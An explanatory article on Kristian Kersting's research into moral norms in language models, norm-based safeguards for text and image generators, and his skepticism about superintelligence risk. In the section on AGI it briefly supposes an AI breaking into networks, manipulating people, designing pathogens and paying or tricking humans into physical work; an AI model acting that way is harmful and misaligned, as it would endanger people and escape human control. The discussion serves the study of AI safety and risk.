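# Kristian Kersting on moral norms in language models and the existential risk of AI

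## Who is Kristian Kersting, and how did his group find moral norms in language models?

Kristian Kersting is a German computer scientist, professor of AI and machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and a researcher at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. He also co-directs hessian.AI, the AI centre of the state of Hesse, and is spokesperson of "Reasonable AI", one of the research clusters in Germany's Excellence Strategy. In German public debate, he plays down warnings about superintelligence but supports regulation and a German AI safety institute.

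Between 2019 and 2022 his group in Darmstadt published several papers on what language models learn about right and wrong. The work grew out of research on prejudice. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan had shown that the statistics of ordinary text carry human stereotypes, for instance about women and prestigious jobs, and that a model trained on such text learns them. Kersting's group asked whether models also learn everyday rules about what one should and should not do from the same text.

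### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A language model works on numbers, so it first turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, words and sentences that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers, so similar meanings end up close together. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which the group used in its first papers, gives every sentence 512 numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions.

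Cosine similarity measures how closely two such arrows point the same way. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 for arrows with the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and -1 for opposite ones.

### The Moral Choice Machine

In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019), Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues turned this measure into a test of moral content. In a 2020 paper with the same title, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues extended the test from single verbs to phrases. Kersting is the last author of both.

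The method starts with an action, say "kill people", and inserts it into ten questions. Among them are "Should I kill people?", "Is it okay to kill people?" and, less happily, "Is it polite to kill people?" Each question has two fixed answers, one affirming and one denying, such as "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not". The encoder turns the question and both answers into embeddings, and the score for that question is

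bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) - cos(b, q)

where q is the question, a the "yes" answer and b the "no" answer. A positive score means that the question lies closer to "yes". The average over all ten questions is the score of the action.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose embeddings had two entries instead of 512, with the question at (3, 4), "yes" at (4, 3) and "no" at (8, 15). The similarity of the question to "yes" is 24/25, or 0.960, and its similarity to "no" is 84/85, or 0.988. The score is 0.960 - 0.988 = -0.028, so the action counts as a "don't".

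Real scores are about as small. In the 2020 paper, "smile" gets 0.034 and "murder" gets -0.051. The 2019 figures are ten times larger, apparently because the team added up the scores from the ten questions instead of averaging them. The border between dos and don'ts is at about -0.02, so an action with a slightly negative score can still count as a do.

Moving to phrases mattered because a verb by itself often has no fixed moral value. "Kill time" scores 0.009 and "kill people" scores -0.047. "Kill a killer", "kill mosquitos" and plain "kill" fall between them, in descending order. A method that looked up the word "kill" in a list would have missed these differences. Other results from the same experiment are harder to defend. "Torture prisoners" scores slightly positive, at 0.003, and "eat animal products", at -0.061, ranks below "kill people". "Eat meat", "be vegetarian" and "pursue the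 truth" are all among the 25 worst actions. Schramowski and colleagues conceded that comparisons between quite different actions are questionable. The method is better at ordering variants of one action.

### Training on other centuries and other kinds of text

If the scores come from the training text, different text should change them. To test this, the team further trained the finished encoder on separate collections: Reuters news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09, digitised books from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, and a set combining religious scriptures with the constitutions of 193 countries. They then ranked 127 actions with each version.

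Some shifts in the rankings seem to reflect social change. "Become a good parent" ranks third in news from 1987, first in 1996–97 and ninth in 2008–09. By then, "go to work" and "go to school" have moved into the top three. "Go to church" ranks eleventh in the religious and constitutional texts and 27th in the latest news.

Other shifts do not. In the religious and constitutional texts, "be moral" falls to 121st place, far below "kill people" at 67th. In the oldest books, "go to church" ranks 110th, while "torture my friend" is among the top five actions. The collections range from about 107,000 sentences for the 1987 news to 230 million for the nineteenth-century books, and many of the phrases never occur in the text used to score them. The verb "divorce" is absent from the 1987 news, yet "divorce my wife" sits near the bottom of that ranking. Such a score can only come from neighbouring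 words or from the encoder's earlier training. The experiment shows that the scores depend on the source text, but it is a weak record of how morals changed over five centuries.

### The moral direction

The Moral Choice Machine needs a question and two answers for everything it scores, but the group's next method did not need the answers. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for a single axis in the embedding space that orders actions from "don't" to "do", which they called the moral direction. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, again with Kersting as last author.

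This time the team used Sentence-BERT, a version of Google's BERT that produces embeddings for whole sentences. They picked 64 verbs, according to the paper's supplement (the methods section gives 54). Some were clearly positive, such as "hug" and "thank", some were clearly negative, such as "murder" and "poison", and some were in between, such as "eat" and "go". They put each verb into the ten questions and averaged the ten embeddings to get one point per verb. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the straight line along which the points spread out most. The friendly verbs lay towards one end of this line, called the first principal component, and the violent ones towards the other.

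Scoring a new phrase then takes one multiplication. With u as the phrase's embedding and m as the direction,

score(u, m) = u · m

The team divided all scores by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", so that the scale runs from -1 to 1. The first component accounts for a modest 25.64% of the variation among the verbs, but the next two have practically no relation to human judgements. The older Universal Sentence Encoder has no comparably clear axis; its first component accounts for 12.11%.

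To compare the model with people, the team asked 29 volunteers in Darmstadt, aged 18 to 35, 117 yes-or-no questions of the form "Should I ...?" A second group answered the same questions online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. After the team removed careless respondents, this group had 234 people from ten countries, most of them in Brazil, India, Britain and the United States. Each action got a human score between -1 (everyone said no) and 1 (everyone said yes). The model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.78 in Darmstadt and 0.79 online, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. The moral direction therefore accounts for about three fifths of the variation in people's answers.

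The examples below, all from the paper, show where the rest lies.

| Action | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | -0.7 | -0.7 | 0.0 |

The researchers calculated the axis without human ratings, which makes its agreement with the Darmstadt answers more impressive. But they did choose the verbs, and that choice strongly affects the result. When they repeated the procedure with three random sets of common verbs, the correlations with the Darmstadt answers were 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01. A different set of obvious dos and don'ts gave almost the same axis as the original. So researchers can find the axis if they already know roughly which verbs mark its ends.

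The team also used the direction to steer a text generator away from toxic sentences. They wrote that nobody should take moral advice from the scores, and that they were not trying to show that models understand morality.

### Whose norms?

BERT learned from English-language books and the English Wikipedia. Schramowski and colleagues therefore expected it to mirror mainly English-speaking cultures of this century, and described the people behind its norms as an unknown group. The table supports this, and also shows that a high average correlation can hide disagreement on the questions that divide people. The online respondents were strongly in favour of eating meat, the Darmstadt volunteers were split, and the model's score was against it.

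In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, again with Kersting as last author, tested whether a model trained on many languages contains many sets of norms. They translated the verbs and questions to cover Arabic, Czech, German, English and Mandarin Chinese, then computed a moral direction for the multilingual model XLM-R and for one single-language model per language.

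XLM-R's scores correlated with the earlier online answers at between 0.74 for Czech and 0.86 for English and Chinese. But the scores in every language were compared with answers from the same 234 people, none of whom had been recruited specifically as a speaker of Arabic or Czech. The correlations therefore show that the model's scores in all five languages roughly match the answers of one international group on whether to steal or to help, but not that the model has captured what Czechs in particular think.

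The team used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological survey that measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They scored its statements with the models and compared the results with surveys from the United States, Germany, the Czech Republic and China. The models differed from language to language, but none reproduced the human pattern of any country. The German and Chinese results were also closer to the English ones in the shared model than in their own models, which suggests that English may influence the other languages.

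It is unclear how much these results reflect culture. The human samples came mostly from universities, and in the three Western countries, people's answers varied more within each country than the national averages did between countries. The team also had to reword many of the statements because the models could not process "not" and "never" correctly. The safest interpretation is that the models' moral scores vary between languages for reasons largely unrelated to the people who speak them. Some of the variation comes from errors. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift", which means "pure poison", a clearly positive score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present.

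### Norms, or the tone of words?

Such errors suggest that the scores throughout this line of work may reflect only whether a sentence contains pleasant or unpleasant words, rather than moral norms. Hämmerl and colleagues found several cases consistent with this explanation. The English model scored "Traitors ... like you!" as mildly good, most likely because of the words "like you". The German model gave "Er schätzt mich" ("He values me") a score of 1.12, above the nominal top of the scale, although the sentence describes nothing that anyone ought to do.

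The doubt starts with how the group chose its verbs. In 2019 Jentzsch and colleagues picked the dos and don'ts from a list of verbs by measuring how close each was to generally pleasant words ("rainbow", "vacation") or unpleasant ones ("cancer", "vomit"). The resulting dos include "brunch" and "picnic", and the don'ts include "rot" and "suppurate". The team then checked the lists against a dictionary of emotional word values, and the two agreed. Their main result, a correlation of 0.73, relates the Moral Choice Machine's scores to this same measure of pleasantness, so it shows that two measures of tone agree but is little evidence about morality. The 2020 paper shows the effect of tone more directly, since "harm people" scores -0.058 but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scores 0.019.

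Some evidence suggests that the moral direction captures more than tone. In the 2021 study, it predicted people's answers to "should" questions fairly well. It also picked the more acceptable of two similar sentences in 84% of 966 pairs from a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, without any training on that benchmark. In one pair, a person hides either because of a game of hide and seek or from someone they have cheated on. Few of the words differ, though "cheated" is itself a negative word. The team compared the direction with random verbs and with other sentence encoders, but neither comparison rules out tone as the explanation. Settling the question would require comparing the direction with a plain sentiment score on the same human answers.

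Language models have become far larger since BERT and the Universal Sentence Encoder, and researchers can now intervene in the models' internal workings instead of only measuring distances between sentences. Several studies from 2026 have used better controls to look for moral norms in newer open models.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate sentences for morality, grammar and the price of an object mentioned in them. The moral ratings closely followed human ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 in three models that they examined in detail, and bad grammar hardly affected them. But the morality of a sentence did affect its grammar rating. On a scale from -10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, gave a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children -3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about paying for clean water 9.29. When the researchers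 reversed the moral component in the models' internal states, this effect disappeared. These models evidently hold a good deal of moral information, but they do not separate it from other kinds of "good".

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, came closest to a direct test. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by some standard: comforting or mocking a crying child (morality), inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip (prudence), greeting or avoiding the host at a party (etiquette). In 14 open models, they located the ten attention heads (components that pass information from earlier words to later ones) with the largest effect on moral answers. The same heads made about the same proportional contribution to answers about the other norms, with a ratio between moral and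 non-moral pairs of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. Adding a single direction to a model's internal state shifted moral verdicts, other verdicts on conduct and even judgements about things.

Liga and colleagues describe the components as general machinery for evaluation, with moral judgement as one use. The components do more than register pleasant words, since the models also needed them on a benchmark of longer moral scenarios. BERT is a different kind of model, so the finding applies to the moral direction only by analogy, but it would explain both the good match with human answers and the odd results for meat and brunch.

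The newer models can still distinguish between standards. When asked what a phrase is "a matter of", the 14 models gave the highest probability to the human annotators' choice of standard in 81 to 92% of cases. Two further studies used the foundations from the questionnaire above to look for finer distinctions within morality. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six foundations in three small models. The directions the detectors learned had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. The average would have been close to 1 if there were a single moral axis, and it was only 0.013 for a matching set of non-moral topics. The six directions are therefore related but distinct, although what they share could still be emotional colouring.

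Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, found separate directions for five moral foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pushing a model along one of these directions raised or lowered its answers on the matching part of a moral questionnaire, nearly always in proportion to the push. The directions were already present before developers tuned the models to follow instructions, which supports the Darmstadt group's original claim that text alone is enough. Tuning then changed the directions in ways that differed between companies. It made care stand out more sharply in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B, and it weakened all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Current chatbots therefore reflect the norms of the companies that tuned them as well as those of the unknown people who wrote their training text, who were the only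 source in 2021.

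## Can learned or written norms make text and image models safer?

Kersting's group also used norms to restrain text and image generators. Its first safeguard relied on the moral direction in BERT. Safe Latent Diffusion steers an image generator away from a list of unwanted subjects, and LlavaGuard checks images against a written policy. All three worked well in the group's own tests, though the headline figures overstate some of the gains.

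### Filtering a language model's next words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every token a probability, and the software draws one from the most likely candidates. In the paper on the moral direction, Schramowski and colleagues added a filter before that draw. BERT scores the text so far with each candidate attached, and the filter deletes candidates that take the score below a threshold, but always keeps at least five so that the text can continue. Because the score doesn't account for later words, the filter may delete "killing" before the harmless "time" can follow.

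The team tried this on OpenAI's GPT-2 with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings. The model completes each opening several times, and Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, scores the results. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic completion.

| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, standard settings | 87% | 47% |
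| GPT-2, the team's settings, no filter | 71% | 29% |
| Word blacklist | 81% | 42% |
| DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) | 58% | 22% |
| PPLM (a classifier adjusts the model's internal state) | 49% | 17% |
| Moral direction, threshold 0 | 31% | 7% |
| Moral direction, threshold 0.5 | 29% | 6% |

The moral direction outperformed every other method, although the PPLM figures come from only 10,000 openings. The team had widened the pool of candidates to give the filter more choice, and this change alone lowered the rate from 87% to 71%. The filter then brought it down to 31%. Extremely toxic completions also became rarer. GPT-2 produced at least one for 9.82% of the openings, DAPT and PPLM for about 2.6%, and the filter with threshold 0 for 1.17%.

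Whether the moral direction measures morality or tone matters less here, because Perspective detects rude and disrespectful comments, and a good detector of unpleasant wording should do well on this test. The result is therefore little evidence that the filter would stop harmful content in polite language. The test also doesn't measure changes in meaning. In one example, plain GPT-2 continues a sentence with a swearword for a person, while with the stricter filter it writes "angel" or "honest person" instead.

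In the TU Darmstadt press release *Tactful machines* (2022), Schramowski pointed out that the method needs no access to a model's parameters. It does need the list of candidate tokens, and OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 did not give the team enough access to try the filter on that model.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

For images, the group used what the generator itself had learned about unwanted content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues worked with Stable Diffusion, an open diffusion model whose developers had trained it on over two billion captioned web images without removing the inappropriate ones.

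A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each of about 50 steps, it predicts the noise still in the image, and the software subtracts part of it. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. To make the image fit the prompt, the software uses classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the software exaggerates the difference.

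e = e0 + g (ep - e0)

Here e0 is the prediction without the prompt, ep is the prediction with it, and g sets how strongly the prompt affects the result. Each prediction is a long list of numbers, one for each entry of the latent.

Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, eu, for a text that names unwanted content. The standard text has 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "weapons" and "cruelty". The formula becomes

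e = e0 + g (ep - e0 - γ), with γ = μ (eu - e0)

The safety term γ pushes the image away from the unwanted content in the same way that ordinary guidance pushes it towards the prompt. The factor μ sets the strength of the push separately for each entry:

μ = min(1, s |ep - eu|) if ep - eu < λ, and 0 otherwise

(The paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its text describes a cap at 1.)

Suppose that for one entry e0 is 0.10, ep is 0.30 and eu is 0.32, with g = 5, s = 1,000 and λ = 0.01. Ordinary guidance gives 1.10. The safety term applies because ep - eu is -0.02, below the threshold λ. The factor μ reaches its cap of 1, γ is 0.22, and the result drops to 0. If eu were 0.05, the difference would be 0.25, above the threshold, and the entry would stay at 1.10.

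A higher threshold λ applies the safety term to more entries, and a higher safety scale s applies it at full strength to more of them. The warm-up is the number of steps before the safety term takes effect. The rough composition is in place by then, so a long warm-up mostly limits the changes to details. Momentum adds a share of the running average of earlier safety terms to the current one, so entries that repeatedly need the same correction get a stronger one. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, which helps remove unwanted content that already fills much of the picture.

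To test the method, the team built I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. They found the prompts by searching the image site Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases from seven areas, such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. Most of the prompts look harmless, and Perspective rated only 1.5% as toxic, so blocking bad words would achieve little.

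The team generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either NudeNet, a nudity detector, or Q16, the Darmstadt group's own classifier for offensive images, flagged it. The table also gives the FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better).

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale s | Threshold λ | Inappropriate images | FID |
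|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.76 |

The maximum setting cuts the rate by about three quarters, from 39% to 9%. Q16 also flags some harmless images, so most of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, and the 39% is probably too high as well. The safeguard is less effective for some prompts. Among 25 prompts, the worst could be expected to produce 96% inappropriate images without the safeguard and 60% at the maximum setting.

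Negative prompts, a simpler technique, did nearly as well, bringing the rate down to 18%. A negative prompt replaces e0 in the ordinary formula with the prediction for the unwanted text. Only the strong and maximum settings of Schramowski and colleagues' method did better, although they wrote that negative prompts work less well than their method. Finer control is the better argument for their method. A negative prompt always changes the image a great deal, whereas the weak setting can remove a splash of blood without changing the rest. With nudity, the medium setting tends to add a bikini and the stronger ones something closer to a dress.

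The paper's claim of no loss in image quality is too generous, because the FID gets worse with every increase in strength. The user study also does not establish the team's conclusion that people slightly preferred the safer images. About 63% of the judgements rated the safer image as good as the original or better, but this figure includes ties, and the other 37% rated the safer image worse.

The method also reduced, but did not remove, a bias learned from the training data. Without it, the prompt "japanese body" produced explicit nudity in over 75% of images, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting lowered these figures to 12% and about 9%. Prompts for the countries that originally had the highest rates still tended to produce more nudity than the others.

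### LlavaGuard

Safe Latent Diffusion has no way to express an exception, such as allowing nudity in a medical textbook. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a vision-language model that takes an image and a written policy as input. The policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons or substance abuse, and animal cruelty, and for each it lists what images should not show and what they may show. The model returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the category and a short reason. Operators can edit the policy, for instance to allow images of cannabis in a country where it is legal.

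An ordinary vision-language model does not follow such a policy reliably. When the team changed the policy, the model underlying LlavaGuard hardly changed its verdicts. The team therefore built a dataset of 5,466 human-labeled examples from a research collection of morally charged pictures and from web searches. Some examples repeat an unsafe image with a policy that permits its category, so the correct answer becomes "safe". The team trained versions of LlavaGuard with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 824 held-out examples.

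Balanced accuracy in the table below is the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe images, so guessing gives 50%. The last column, calculated from the paper's published scores, shows how often each guard followed a policy exception.

| Guard | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Exceptions respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.8% | 91.4% | 89% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.7% | 86.7% | 86% |
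| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 56.0% | 82% |
| ImageGuard | 71.0% | 83.3% | 17% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 66.9% | 45.2% | 55% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 0.6% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3 gets every exception right because it labels almost everything safe, so the last column is of little use without the one before it. LlavaGuard is the only guard that does well in both columns, but it had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same collection, with labels based on the same default policy. On images from other sources, people agreed with 88% of its safety verdicts and 81% of its reasons. However, they were reviewing the model's answers, which makes agreement more likely than if they had judged the images from scratch.

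LlavaGuard can check training data as well as generated images. Helff and colleagues ran it over the 1.3 million images in ImageNet, a standard dataset for image recognition. It rated about 20,000 as unsafe, whereas the older Q16 had flagged more than 40,000. Much of the difference came from pictures of weapons. On inspection, the team found that Q16 did not distinguish harmless ones from illegal ones, while LlavaGuard rated as safe about 25,000 of the 36,000 images it put in the weapons and drugs category.

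### How such safeguards compare in 2025 and 2026

In much of the newer work on image generators, researchers try to erase a concept such as nudity from the model. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) compares several methods on the I2P prompts by counting how often NudeNet detects an exposed body part. Unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 751 detections. UCE, MACE and ESD, which edit the model's weights, reduce this to 165, 123 and 55. SAFREE, which like Safe Latent Diffusion does not change the weights, has 82, and the paper's own method has 25. These counts cover only nudity, so they are not comparable with the percentages from 2022.

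The ranking does not hold for other generators. On a version of the newer model FLUX.1-dev, *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that UCE barely helped and that ESD produced more unsafe images than using no safeguard. The paper's own method left 1.7% of the images flagged, a reduction of 79%.

Combining safeguards does not always help either. Schramowski and colleagues got their best results by applying Safe Latent Diffusion to Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content from the training images. But *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that such guidance fails once developers have erased concepts from a model, probably because Safe Latent Diffusion depends on what the generator has learned about the content it should avoid. The Darmstadt team had advised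 against removing all such material from training data.

Researchers still use the group's test materials. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Q16 as an independent check on three generations of Stable Diffusion. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats Q16 and NudeNet as legacy detectors and considers their results alongside a vision-language model's judgments. It also warns that a method can get a low unsafe rate just by ruining the images. Fixed classifiers also have narrow coverage. According to *InGuard* (2026), Stable Diffusion's built-in checker flags sexual content, but detecting gore requires a separate test or an adapted detector.

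These gaps favour guards that follow a written policy, and LlavaGuard now has rivals of this kind, such as *SafeVision* (2025). Comparisons between guards depend heavily on the test set-up. *KidsNanny* (2026), which also tests LlavaGuard, scored Google's ShieldGemma 2 at 76.7% on a benchmark of sexual images where Google's own team had reported 64.2%. Because a single model's score can vary this much, LlavaGuard's 18-point lead over GPT-4o on its own test set is encouraging but not conclusive. None of these safeguards reliably stops someone who tries to defeat it.

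### Can developers write values into a model?

The group's safeguards differ in how much control people have over the norms. With the moral direction, an operator can change the threshold but cannot correct a particular judgement, such as BERT's low score for eating meat. Safe Latent Diffusion lets the operator add or delete terms, but what counts as "harassment" still depends on the images and captions the generator learned from. A LlavaGuard policy can spell out exceptions, and anyone can read and object to it, but a trained network still has to interpret the wording and sometimes gets it wrong.

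Three researchers discussed this problem at a press briefing in August 2026, recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). The moderator asked whether developers can put values into a model in machine-readable form. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, said that developers cannot insert rules one for one into language models, because these are large neural networks. Instead, they train a model on many examples of how to behave and hope that the behaviour carries over to new situations.

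Kersting did not fully agree with Geiping. He said that Geiping's account might describe what companies do now, but that neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules. He gave LlavaGuard as an example, since its users write down what counts as safe. He also mentioned work that applies logical rules to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs.

His description fits a method from his own group. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle et al., 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a language model's activations down into features, many of which match human concepts. The method first builds a dictionary of concepts from these features. While the language model runs, the method checks which concepts are active, treats each as a logical statement, and applies rules that a user has written. For instance, if "bridge", "San Francisco"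 and "USA" are active, a rule can derive "Golden Gate Bridge". Safety rules work the same way, and the system can then strengthen or suppress activations to change the output. The method clearly outperformed its baselines in tests on logic puzzles and on recognising unsafe text.

This supports Kersting's claim that people can give a model explicit rules, but it does not answer most of Geiping's point. Although the rule is exact, the concepts in it usually are not, because the method learns from labelled examples which features signal "hate" and how strong the signal must be. If the method fails to detect a concept, the rule does not apply. LlavaGuard is weaker support for Kersting because it is a neural network that learned from examples to follow policies, much as Geiping described. Kersting said that one can give a model certain rules, but he did not claim that this is always the solution.

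Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg, agreed with Kersting that some control is possible. Researchers can find a dimension for a value inside a model and use it to steer the model's behaviour, but she called such methods brittle, with side effects that are hard to predict. In the study by Liga, Yu and Magnini, steering a model's moral verdicts also shifted its other judgements, which supports her view. Lauscher added that individuals are not consistent in their values, and that a pluralistic society has to work out what it wants before it can address the technical problem.

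Kersting also raised an old problem from AI research. A list of the conditions under which a car will start is never complete, because there is always another way for it to fail. A written policy for images is incomplete in the same way. LlavaGuard leaves the cases that nobody listed to the trained model, so its behaviour in those cases again depends on examples.

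## Why does Kersting give little weight to warnings about superintelligence?

Kersting thinks that AGI is too far away and too poorly defined to deserve the same attention as the problems AI already causes. He made this case most fully at a press briefing on 1 December 2023, transcribed in *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (Science Media Center Germany, 2023). The briefing took place a day after the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release and shortly after OpenAI had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Earlier that year, researchers and executives had warned in open letters that people could lose control of AI, and in one letter they had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

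Kersting shared the panel with Holger Hoos, an AI researcher at RWTH Aachen University; Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist in Tübingen; and Marcus Liwicki, who works on machine learning in Luleå, Sweden. None of them thought AGI was close, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Kersting favoured regulating AI straight away and had no objection to asking "what if?", but he did not want AGI to take over the discussion.

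### No AGI in his lifetime

Kersting said that he would not live to see AGI "in the very broad definition". He was about 50, so this is a forecast for roughly the next three decades. The broad definition requires a single system that can do everything people can, including with their hands. He pointed out that ChatGPT could not even blow out its birthday candle. He said that robotics researchers have great respect for how hard it is to grasp things, and gave playing the cello, driving after a few lessons and baking a pizza as further examples of difficult tasks. He said that people always laugh at the pizza, but that it is hard to teach to a machine. Dough stretches, sticks and tears, and a cook has to feel this and adjust. A machine built only to make pizza would not count, because the same system must also be able to learn the violin.

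Kersting had doubts about a single system that does everything, but he expected AI to keep improving. In a newspaper column, Kersting (2022) had suggested that top programmers might soon face AI systems in a contest like the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue.

Dexterity is a reasonable part of a definition of human-level ability, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. At the briefing, a journalist asked whether an AI without a sense of touch might still surpass people in many intellectual fields. Kersting answered that one could imagine various gradations, then turned to the logical limits of AGI. The question deserved a fuller answer, because breaking into computer networks, manipulating people and designing a pathogen are mostly intellectual tasks, and a system good at them could pay or trick people into doing the manual work.

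An AI's lack of hands would still limit some scenarios. If it cannot run power stations or chip factories, it needs people to run them and so has a reason to keep them alive. Kersting did not make this argument, but it is the best way to connect his pizza example with existential risk. The argument applies more to extinction than to loss of control, since a system can depend on people and still do great damage.

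### How the forecast looks three years later

AI has advanced fastest in mathematical and logical reasoning, which the panel treated as a weakness. Liwicki said in 2023 that language models had passed university mathematics exams because they reproduced what they had read. Hoos said strong logic systems existed, but nobody had combined them sensibly with language models. In August 2025 he still considered GPT-5 very poor at logical reasoning compared with people (Science Media Center Germany, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?*, 2025).

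These assessments are now out of date. In early December 2026, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, an old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The model could not have copied the answer from its training data.

Kersting's position was harder to refute than those of his colleagues. He said in 2023 that mathematics was exciting but not essential to AGI, and compared it to chess, which people had treated as a test of intelligence until a machine mastered it. He found social norms, the subject of his own research, much more interesting. His position is consistent, but it makes his forecast hard to test, because a system that lacks even one human skill is not AGI in his sense, however much else it can do.

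Hoos had named two tests that he would take as signs that AGI was getting closer. One was the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of short conversations when it had instructions to play a persona. The other was fully autonomous driving, which Hoos considered very difficult and a long way off. Waymo now sells driverless taxi rides in several American cities, but its cars do not yet drive everywhere people do.

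Manual skill remains the strongest support for Kersting's forecast. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a robot, controlled by its model π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not part of its training. That is a step towards the flexibility he had in mind, but the robot made mistakes, and its tasks were far simpler than playing a violin. No single robot comes close to having the range of skills on his list.

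Current forecasts mostly concern intellectual work, and they differ widely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg means a system that can do the intellectual tasks an ordinary person can, which is much less than Kersting's definition requires. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

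Kersting would be in his late sixties in 2040, so even the more cautious of these two forecasters expects full automation within his likely lifetime. Both forecasters could be wrong, and neither is predicting exactly what Kersting ruled out. His prediction may still come true, but he stated it with more confidence than the evidence now supports.

The dispute is partly about how to define AGI. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a briefing from a German network of AI experts, notes that definitions range from functional intelligence to conscious experience. Hoos's 2025 definition included emotional intelligence. If the definition is demanding enough, "no AGI for decades" could be true even if AI came to outperform people at most kinds of research in that time.

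### Does logic rule AGI out?

Kersting also argued that AGI cannot exist. He took it to mean a system that solves any task anyone thinks of, one after another without end. But logic shows that some statements are true or false even though we will never find the proof, so a machine that finds every truth is impossible.

He did not name a theorem, but the argument resembles Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms that a computer could list, that is free of contradictions and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed that there is always a statement about whole numbers that such a set can neither prove nor disprove. Adding that statement as an axiom only produces a larger set with another such statement. Alan Turing found a related limit in 1936: no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually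 stop.

These results show that no machine can solve every problem. People cannot either, so the results do not rule out a machine that matches or surpasses them. AGI in the usual sense only has to do the tasks that humans can do. A superintelligence has to go well beyond those, but it does not have to solve every problem, just as a chess program can beat every human player without having solved chess.

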